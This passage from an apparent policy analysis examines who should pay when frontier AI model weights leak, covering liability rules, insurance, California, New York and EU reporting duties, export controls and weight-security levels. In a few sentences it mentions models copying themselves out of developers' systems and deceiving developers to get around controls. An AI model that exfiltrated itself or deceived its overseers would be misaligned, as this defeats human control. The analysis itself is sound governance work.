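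Gopal and colleagues suggest, as one option, a liability cap modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. This American law on nuclear accidents limits plant operators' total liability and requires them to carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund for larger accidents. A cap would make AI risks easier to insure, but it would have to be high enough to keep staged leaks unprofitable. A shared fund could also weaken deterrence. If ten developers split the cost of every leak equally, a developer that staged a leak would bear only a tenth of its cost.

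### Recent bills

Several recent American proposals would change who pays for harm done by AI models, though none appears to be mainly about leaked weights. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity.

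In a summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories and out of their reach. The same reasoning applies to proving that a developer staged a leak. But according to the summary, the rule applies to those who "develop and release" powerful systems, and a developer could argue that it never released a stolen model. A legislature that wants to cover leaks should name them explicitly.

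The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would treat powerful models as products and allow joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. If this liability covered companies that receive copies of the weights, a customer whose employee leaked them could be liable along with the developer.

*Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a commentary by the law firm Leake Andersson, describes another bill that would make developers strictly liable for dangerous defects even if they had taken "all possible care". The bill makes an exception for harm caused by a substantial modification of the system. If a court decided that retraining a leaked model to stop it refusing requests was a substantial modification, the developer would escape liability in many of the cases that matter most.

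The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) would move the law in the opposite direction. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms are those involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

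This would bring back the problem of proof and make it harder. Even if an enforcer proved that a developer had staged a leak, the developer could say that it wanted the weights public but never intended anyone to get hurt. The enforcer would then have to prove that the developer was reckless about the harm. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires the safety protocol to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. An enforcer could use a false description as evidence, but publishing an accurate one would help protect the developer from liability.

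Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern the development of frontier AI, because judges and juries with no special expertise would end up setting the first real safety standards. This objection applies more to negligence, where a court must decide what counts as reasonable security, than to a fixed charge for leaks, which requires no such judgement.

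Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers liability for misuse together with the benefits a model brings to people other than its developer. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may build or share too little. That is a reason to limit strict liability for leaks to models dangerous enough to justify restricting their release.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

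A developer cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full amount they owe "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that a person with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. An electricity company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company can lose only its $100 million.

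Suppose an AI developer has a 2% chance each year of a model leak that would cause $100 billion of harm. A security programme costing $300 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. This would prevent an average of $1 billion in harm each year, so the programme is worth the money to society.

Whether the programme is worth its cost to the developer depends on the developer's assets and the liability rule. Under strict liability, the programme cuts the developer's annual chance of losing its assets from 2% to 1%, so it saves an average of 1% of them each year. Under a negligence rule that counts the programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it avoids all liability and saves an average of 2% each year.

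| Developer's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $400 million |
| $40 billion | $400 million | $800 million |

The developer with $2 billion will not buy the $300 million programme under either rule, the one with $20 billion will buy it only under the negligence rule, and the one with $40 billion will buy it under both. Shavell proves more generally that when injurers may be unable to pay, a negligence rule can make them careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability can. This counts against relying on strict liability alone, although it assumes that courts can tell whether a developer took proper care.

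The same limit applies to staged leaks, so a struggling company with $60 million left can lose at most $60 million, even if the enforcer proves that it staged the leak. No fine can outweigh a gain of $100 million unless the enforcer can seize the gain too. A rich company could create the same problem on purpose by putting its weights in a subsidiary that owns little else. Shavell suggests extending liability to parent companies and others who can control the injurer and have assets of their own.

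Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each has net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. It was less certain that startups could, because much of their value lies in software, which is hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and in staff, who can leave. The largest startups have since grown enormously, so they could probably pay a leak charge of $100 million easily. A pandemic or a widespread attack on infrastructure could still cost far more than any of these companies could pay.

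Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, and Shavell mentions imprisonment as one remedy. But few legislators would imprison a manager for a theft the manager did nothing to cause, so the prosecutor would again have to prove fault. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) treats the inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit as reasons to regulate safety directly. For AI models, such regulation could include duties to secure the weights.

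### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, and it can make a poorly funded developer give more weight to the harm it might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes a person with $100,000 in assets who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

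How insurance affects care depends on whether the insurer can see the customer's precautions. If it can, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the premium by $500, whereas without insurance the customer would save only $100. If it can't, insurance makes customers less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents.

An insurer can inspect a developer's locks, access rules and monitoring, but it can't see whether the developer wants a leak. If a policy covers the whole $100 million leak charge, a developer that stages a leak pays nothing unless someone proves intent, so its average cost falls from $120 million back to $25 million. Insurers can refuse to pay for deliberate acts, but they would need evidence of intent. They might be somewhat better than the enforcer at finding it if the policy gave them access to the developer's logs.

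The law should therefore stop developers from insuring against the leak charge. A developer would have to pay the first $100 million from its own funds, and the policy would cover victims' claims above that amount. The developer would also need to show that it had the $100 million. Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement like this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful the insured are, because it does not reduce anyone's incentive to be careful.

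Insurance for the largest claims barely exists. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payment for any one claim. Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised, jointly owned insurer. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the research had other funding. A jointly owned insurer might inspect its members' security closely, since all of them would pay for one member's leak. But the members, though competitors, could also develop a common interest in calling every leak a theft.

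### Willingness to report a theft

A developer that discovers its weights were stolen may be the only one besides the thief who knows. Suppose the developer owes $100 million for any theft, and outsiders have a 30% chance of finding out if it stays silent. Reporting the theft then costs the developer $100 million, while silence costs $30 million on average. Strict liability would therefore discourage developers from giving a warning when it would be most useful.

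Kaplow and Shavell's principle suggests reducing the charge for a reported theft to $30 million. That discount would undo the leak charge, because a developer planning to stage a leak could report a theft, pay $30 million and wait for the weights to appear online.

A better arrangement is to make the $100 million due only when the weights become public, whether or not the developer has reported a theft. A report, true or false, would then not change what the developer owes. To encourage reporting, the enforcer could add a separate penalty for hiding a known theft.

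Early reports can also reduce the harm. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a toxic spill, where a quick warning lets others limit the damage. After a weight theft, a warning could give software companies time to fix flaws the model can exploit, and police might catch the thief before the weights spread.

Some developers would still keep quiet about a theft because it can frighten investors and customers, regardless of the developer's legal liability. A strong penalty for concealment could even tempt managers to look less carefully for thefts, since a developer cannot report one it has not noticed. An enforcer would have to treat deliberate ignorance of a theft as concealment.

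### Is it fair to charge the victims of theft?

Some developers will be held liable for leaks they could not have prevented. It seems harsh to fine a company $100 million because a foreign intelligence service broke in and published its model.

One argument for making a company liable for every leak is that it chose to build something dangerous and profits from it, so a charge it expects to pay once in 50 years is a cost of doing business, like guarding the weights. This is convincing for a charge that averages $2 million a year, but less so for unlimited damages after a catastrophe nobody at the company wanted.

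Legislators could excuse developers that suffered an unstoppable attack, but a developer that staged a leak could then try to fake one. The excuse would be harder to abuse if developers had to prove the attack using records they did not control, such as those of their cloud provider. Some honest developers could not do this and would still have to pay.

A leak charge would also give thieves leverage over developers. A thief holding the weights could demand nearly $100 million not to publish them, because the developer would owe that much if they came out. The hackers who broke into Mistral in May 2026 made a similar threat with stolen source code. The thief could still publish the weights after being paid. A legislature could ban such payments, but it would then have to detect them.

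### Researchers and smaller companies

Making developers pay for recipients' leaks would discourage them from sharing weights with outside researchers. Suppose the charge for a leak were $100 million and sharing with 4,000 researchers carried a 98% chance of one, as in the earlier example. The developer's expected cost would be $98 million, so it would hardly ever share a model that widely.

This is partly what the rule should achieve, since sharing that widely is close to publishing. A developer could still give ten carefully chosen laboratories a copy each. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, that would cost the developer about $1 million on average. Many other researchers could work with the model through an API, but some safety research requires the weights, for example to examine the calculations inside the model, and a cautious company might refuse to share even ten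 copies. A regulator could pay the charge for laboratories it had approved, but then a leak from one of them would cost the developer nothing, and the developer could be tempted to stage one there.

The rule would also favour rich companies. A $100 million charge would inconvenience Google but could bankrupt a startup. Asset requirements make this worse by excluding some companies that ought to be allowed to operate. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of losses but causes only $100,000 on average. A requirement to hold $2 million would shut out an operator that could easily pay for the average harm.

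This objection is weaker for leading AI models, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing one is not small. A rule limited to dangerous models would not affect most startups and university groups. The threshold would need regular revision, though, since the cost of reaching a given level of ability tends to fall, and smaller companies would eventually cross it.

### Proving that the leaked model caused the harm

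Suppose criminals use a leaked model to attack a hospital's computers. The hospital may never find out which model they used. Even if police recover a copy, the model's developer can argue that the criminals would have succeeded with an open-weight model instead. This argument becomes more convincing as more good models become freely available.

The developer can also blame the criminals. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses the legal principle that someone else's intervening act can break the chain of causation between a defendant and the harm. A developer might argue that a user broke the chain by getting around the model's safeguards. The paper would require the developer to prove who the user was and that the user had defeated the safeguards, and possibly that the safeguards were good enough. A developer whose weights had leaked could seldom identify the user, so under this rule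 the defence would seldom succeed.

Gopal and colleagues' proposal deals with the intervening act by making the developer pay no matter who causes the harm, but victims would still have to connect the catastrophe to the model. A fixed charge for publication would avoid this problem, because the enforcer would only need to identify the weights and show that they are public. The charge would not compensate anyone by itself, but the government could put the money into a fund for people harmed by AI models whose makers cannot be identified or cannot pay.

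### Developers and insiders the rule does not reach

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes between defendants whom nobody can find and defendants who cannot pay. If an enforcer can identify and reach a developer only half the time, it can compensate by doubling the penalty, but this achieves nothing if the developer doesn't have the money.

An anonymous group might train a capable model and put it online without admitting ownership. An ownership test would not help much, because an investigator would not know whose original to compare the model with. Anonymous release is unlikely for the most expensive models, since the group would need a great deal of computing power and the supplier would have records. It is more plausible for an altered version of a model that somebody else has already published.

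Foreign developers are a bigger gap. An American court can order a Chinese company to pay, but collecting the money is difficult unless the company has assets in the United States or in a country that will enforce the judgment. The enforcer could bar the company from the American market until it paid, but that would matter very little to a company without many American customers. A foreign state that wanted the weights public could also reimburse the developer for any fine, so deterring the leak would require some consequence for the state itself.

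The rule also has little direct effect on an insider who leaks weights out of conviction, because the employer pays the charge. Such an employee may believe that powerful AI should belong to everyone and be willing to lose a job over it. The employee could not come close to paying a fine large enough to deter a company. The employer would have a strong reason to restrict access and watch for unusual copying, which may prevent some of these leaks. But an employee who hated the company would have a new reason to leak its weights, because the leak would cost it $100 million.

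## Security and reporting duties that apply whatever the intent

Lawmakers can require developers to secure their weights, log who handles them and report any loss. An enforcer then has to prove only that a developer neglected one of these duties, not that it intended a leak. A careful developer owes nothing after a theft, so these duties are fairer than charging developers for every leak. But a developer can meet every duty and still stage a leak. California and the European Union already have rules of this kind, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The two American laws do little about a leak that has not yet hurt anyone.

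### From duty to penalty

A law could require a developer to list every place it stores the weights, have two people approve each copy, send its access logs to an outside body, and report any loss within 72 hours.

An auditor tests these controls before any leak, for example by trying to copy a harmless file the size of the weights to see whether an alarm goes off. If the real weights later appear online, the developer has to report the loss and hand over its records, which the enforcer checks against the logs held outside the company. If one engineer copied the weights without a second approval, the developer has broken the law and pays the same fine whether the engineer was careless, angry or following orders. A developer that reports late pays a separate fine.

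Such a law makes staging a leak riskier. The people behind the leak must either break a rule, which exposes the company to a fine, or follow the rules and leave a record of who approved each copy. The enforcer can question everyone named in that record.

An auditor can check whether two people approved a copy, but not whether they gave an honest reason. If everyone whose approval the law requires wants the weights to leak, the approvals will be in order and the logs will be accurate, so the enforcer may find no breach.

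A law could close much of this gap by also fining a developer that cannot explain how its weights leaked. Nuclear operators have a similar duty to account for their plutonium, but inspectors can measure how much plutonium is missing. Copying weights creates no such shortfall because the original stays in place. An honest developer might be unable to explain a theft by a skilled intruder who erased the traces, so a stricter duty to explain would come closer to making developers liable for every leak.

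Penalties also have to be large enough to cancel the expected gain from a staged leak. If a developer would gain $100 million from the leak, as in the earlier example, and the enforcer finds a breach of duty in 60% of staged leaks, the fine would have to be about $167 million.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that the framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum level of protection. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, so a developer that promises little protection has little risk of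 being fined for failing to provide it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), accessing weights without authorisation or removing them from the developer's systems counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief could therefore post a dangerous model online, and the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the law until someone was hurt, when a warning would be much less useful.

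The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. If a model copied itself out of the developer's systems, the developer might have to report it even without an injury, because another category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Accidental publication has no category of its own. An enforcer could treat a stranger's download of an exposed file as unauthorised access, but that category applies only if an injury follows.

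SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer "deploys" a new model, which means making it available to others. A developer that stages a leak has done this, while one whose model is stolen has not. The developer that staged the leak could be fined for skipping the report, but the enforcer would first have to prove that it was behind the leak. A $1 million fine would also be trivial next to a gain of $100 million.

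### New York's RAISE Act

New York's first version of the RAISE Act was much better suited to leaks. National Law Review lists theft, inadvertent release, unauthorised access and escape of weights among the incidents that developers would have had to report within 72 hours. Demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm was required, but the harm itself didn't have to have happened. "Escape" would presumably have covered a model that copied itself outside the developer's systems. The version the governor signed in December 2025 also required annual audits by third parties.

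Lawmakers then amended the act to bring it closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws now have the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, though New York exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The amended act also adopts California's term "critical safety incident", and it appears to adopt the rule that weight theft counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act does not require third-party audits and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

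*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the final act kept the 72-hour reporting deadline. A report filed that quickly may not contain much. According to IRMI, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. An enforcer investigating a leak would still have to ask for the access logs and the list of people who held copies. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a victim cannot sue under it.

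### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring, in Article 55, "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for the equipment that holds them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act applies to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

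The Act allowed the European Commission to fine these developers from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, more than the gain in the earlier example. To impose a fine, the Commission has to find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted a leak, but a developer that took reasonable care can avoid a fine.

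Developers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines these by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a leak does not automatically qualify. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers some leaks directly. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights by a person or by the model itself, within five days of learning that its model was involved. It is less clear whether an employee's mistaken upload to a public folder would count as a breach.

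The Code also requires signatories to keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, monitor access, and set up alerts for copying to devices outside their control. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed the Code, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but can choose another way to show that its security is adequate.

Signatories to the Code need not apply its security measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. If a leaked model counts as downloadable, a leak of the world's most capable model could exempt every signatory's weaker models. The exemption makes sense after an announced release, since there is less reason to guard a model when anyone can download a better one. But the Code would be safer if a leak triggered a review instead of an automatic exemption.

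| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Theft or exfiltration of weights | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Apparently the same | Reportable under the Code without injury, if the breach is serious |
| Accidental release | No separate category | Apparently none, though the first version had one | Unclear unless serious harm follows |
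| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Five days for exfiltration, under the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Does a leak count as a release? | No | Apparently not | No |

### Attempts to override the state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order intended to curb state regulation of AI, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An order can tell federal agencies to challenge state laws in court or withhold money from states, but it cannot repeal those laws. Congress could override them, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two federal proposals from June 2026: a draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and OpenAI's plan to write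 recent and pending state laws into federal law.

No federal law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to have passed by early December 2026. A federal law that copied California's definition would have the same main defect, which is that a developer has no duty to report a stolen model until somebody is hurt.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

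- internal controls on what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives their reports.

The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

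Weight security is not among the four layers that Mascellino describes, and *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) does not mention it. The companies promise to stop their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, which would help prevent a model from copying itself out. An auditor could also choose to examine how a company stores its weights. But a company could apparently keep every promise in the accord and still guard its weights poorly against thieves and insiders.

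This is a step back from the promises leading developers made to the Biden administration in July 2023. In AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they agreed to invest in protecting unreleased weights against cyberattacks and insiders, and they agreed that weights should be "released only when intended". Both agreements are voluntary. Trump called the new one morally binding, but nobody can fine a company for breaking it.

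A separate, unpublished federal plan may include custody rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that during a 30-day government review, submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limits on employees' access. That would protect a model just before launch, when leaks are common. But the plan appears to leave out open-weight models, and it is unclear whether the restrictions would continue after the 30 days.

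### Export control as a custody rule

Export controls also restrict some transfers of weights. A company needs a licence to send a controlled item abroad or to share controlled technology with a foreign person at home. The US government can impose civil penalties for a violation without proving intent, though a criminal conviction requires proof of wilfulness.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced export licensing for model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives the threshold as 10<sup>26</sup> training calculations. The rule covered only closed models, so a developer could deliberately publish its weights without a licence.

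A leak could also have raised the rule's threshold. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule exempted any model whose training took less computation than the most advanced published model. If someone leaked a model whose training took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and the leaked weights counted as published, every closed model below that figure could have fallen outside the rule, including competitors' models. A leak could affect competitors' models in a similar way under the EU Code.

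The weights rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice later. In June 2026, Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* still described the entry for weights as unenforced but not repealed.

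The same month, on 12 June, the Commerce Department issued Anthropic a directive that led the company to switch off its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the directive unprecedented because it treated the model itself as controlled technology and use of the model over the internet as an export. In three earlier opinions, BIS had said that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. An Anthropic customer sued. On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

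The directive would have barred Anthropic from sending its weights to a foreign laboratory without a licence, but its known terms did not require the company to guard them better, log access or report a theft. Export controls in general are a weak way to make companies protect what they hold, because a company that fails to stop a thief has not clearly exported anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* requires authorisation for any act that causes a release of controlled technology to a foreign person, which describes the thief's conduct better than the company's.

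### Do leaked weights count as published?

Leaked weights probably count as "published" under American export rules once anyone can download them, although the regulations leave some room for argument. The rules do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is published, which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines as "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". One of its examples is posting on a website open to the public, and the definition does not require the owner's consent.

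The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered this problem when it revised the definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). One commenter objected that the definition did not seem to address information posted "by someone other than the rightful owner". BIS agreed, and replied that other laws and regulations dealt with such cases. Another commenter warned of intentional abuse, but BIS confirmed that published technology falls outside its rules.

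The strongest argument against treating leaked weights as published is that the developer never permitted anyone to share them. A lawyer could say that restrictions, such as a confidentiality agreement, still apply to the weights. But BIS said in 2016 that copyright does not count as a restriction for this purpose, and strangers who download a torrent have not signed any agreement with the developer. The State Department had proposed keeping military data under its own controls if someone published it without government authorisation. BIS's definition had no such provision, and BIS did not add one.

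Whether material counts as published also depends on its availability. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its *EAR Definitions FAQs* (2016) that a thesis is not published unless it is readily available in the university library. By the same reasoning, weights that a thief sells privately to three buyers remain controlled, while weights in a public torrent probably do not.

If the export exemption for published material covers leaked weights, the government could still pursue a thief or an insider for giving the weights to a foreign person before they became public, but it could not use the export rules against people who downloaded and shared them afterwards. The exemption gives a developer no reason to stage a leak, because it also covers an open release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the exemption a "plausible out" for Anthropic from the June directive.

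BIS could change this with a short amendment. The definition already has an exception for computer files that can direct a machine to make a gun, so those files stay controlled after someone posts them online. A similar exception for the weights of dangerous models would let the government act against companies that host or export leaked copies.

### How well a developer can protect its weights

A security duty needs a standard, and the best-known one for weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, describes 38 ways of attacking weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

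| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Roughly what they can spend |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Several days and $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Several weeks and $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months and $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
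| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and that reaching it would take years of work and help from national security agencies. Anthropic adopted stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but said the measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

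Attackers may now also include the models themselves, as in the Hugging Face break-in. RAND's levels mainly address human attackers, and a company that can stop a criminal group might still fail to contain a model that already works inside its systems.

One strong and fairly simple protection is to limit how much data can leave the system that holds the weights, as Anthropic did in 2025. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If no more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave without special approval, copying it out would take 200 days, or 50 if the thief first compressed it to half a byte per weight. A lawmaker could require such a limit, and an auditor could test it. If the weights leaked anyway, the enforcer would know to ask whether someone had raised the limit.

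### Separating the careless from the unlucky

A security duty that nobody can meet doesn't help an enforcer identify careless developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 careless developers and 20 careful ones suffer leaks, and the law requires SL3. The enforcer finds that 16 of the careless developers and two of the careful ones were in breach, so 89% of those in breach were careless. If the law had required SL5, all 40 would have been in breach, and the chance that any one of them was careless would still be 50%.

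Fining all 40 would amount to liability for every leak. A lawmaker who wants such liability would do better to impose it openly, with a charge of the right size, than to write a security standard that every developer will fail.

If the law requires only SL3, a developer that meets it can blame a foreign intelligence service for a leak, and the enforcer cannot reply that good security would have prevented the theft. The law could again demand proof from records the developer does not control, but a skilled state attacker may leave no trace in them. The enforcer can be stricter about leaks that SL3 should prevent, such as one employee acting alone to copy the file.

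The required security level could start at SL3 for today's dangerous models and rise to SL4 after a fixed date, as protection improves. Reporting duties could apply immediately, because even a developer that cannot stop a state from stealing its weights can report the theft within 72 hours of discovering it.

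## When a state says the leak was not its decision

A government accused of leaking an AI model can deny it more safely than a company can, because it controls the records and witnesses and no court can force it to hand them over. International law also treats a private company's act as the state's only in narrow circumstances. American strategists faced a similar problem in the 2000s, when they debated whether to punish a country if terrorists obtained its nuclear material without its approval. Some favored punishment regardless of intent, while others warned that this would make governments hide thefts.

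### Evidence inside the accused country

Suppose the weights of a powerful model appear online, and other governments suspect that the developer's home government ordered the release. The access logs, internal messages and engineers are all in the home country. The police there can question everyone involved, and the government can keep what they find secret. Foreign investigators have to rely on outside evidence, such as the hosting site's records, intercepted messages or testimony from an engineer who has fled abroad.

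The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it cannot search an office or arrest a witness. When Bosnia sued Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica, the court declined Bosnia's request to demand uncensored records from Serbia's top defence council. In 2007 it ruled that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, but it did not find that Serbia had committed it. The UN Security Council can enforce the court's judgments, but the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, can each veto enforcement.

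A government also has more people to blame than a company does. It can say that the company disobeyed it, that an employee acted alone or that a foreign hacker stole the file. Outsiders often cannot rule out these explanations. Experts suspected the Chinese government of the Titan Rain attacks on American computers, but according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, the culprits could have been rogue Chinese civilians or another country making the attacks look Chinese.

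Accusers also make mistakes. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that in 1998 American investigators blamed Iraq for break-ins into military computers that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. The United States sent a strike team there before learning that the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### When a company's act becomes the state's

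The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, set out the usual rules. They are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding custom. A state is responsible for what its officials do in their official role, even if they disobey orders. A government therefore cannot escape responsibility by blaming a rogue officer who used an official position to release the weights.

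The conduct of private people and companies counts as the state's if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. State ownership of a company is not enough by itself.

The leading case on control is *Nicaragua v. United States*. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that this did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, including arming the rebels.

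Suppose a ministry funds an AI laboratory, appoints some of its directors and tells it that open models are good for the country. If the laboratory then stages a leak, the *Nicaragua* test probably isn't met. A phone call from the ministry telling the laboratory to release that model would meet it, but an enforcer would need evidence of the call.

Even proof that a state ordered a leak would not make it responsible unless the leak also broke one of its international obligations. No treaty appears to forbid states from publishing model weights. Governments that wanted such a treaty could learn from the second half of the *Nicaragua* judgment and also forbid states from paying for, encouraging or assisting a release. An enforcer might find evidence of a payment even if it could not prove who gave the final order.

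### The duty not to look away

States also have a weaker duty that applies even when they did not order the act. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines off the coast of Albania, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania was responsible anyway, because it watched that stretch of water so closely that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge, and it had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate the rights of other states.

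Because Albania controlled the area, Britain could hardly obtain direct proof, so the court also let it rely more freely on inference. But the inferences had to leave no reasonable doubt, and Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines.

An enforcer could make a similar argument about a government that monitors its AI companies closely. If officials sat in on a laboratory's meetings and read its security reports, they probably knew that it was planning a leak. The enforcer would have to prove that officials knew about the plan, but not that they ordered the leak.

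The argument has a gap, though, because it is unclear whether publishing weights violates another state's rights. The mines endangered any ship that passed, but a leaked model may do no harm until someone in a third country misuses it, and the home government may never have heard of that person.

Winning may not bring prompt payment either. The court awarded Britain about £844,000, and the two countries did not settle the debt until 1992.

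### Punishing states for lost nuclear material

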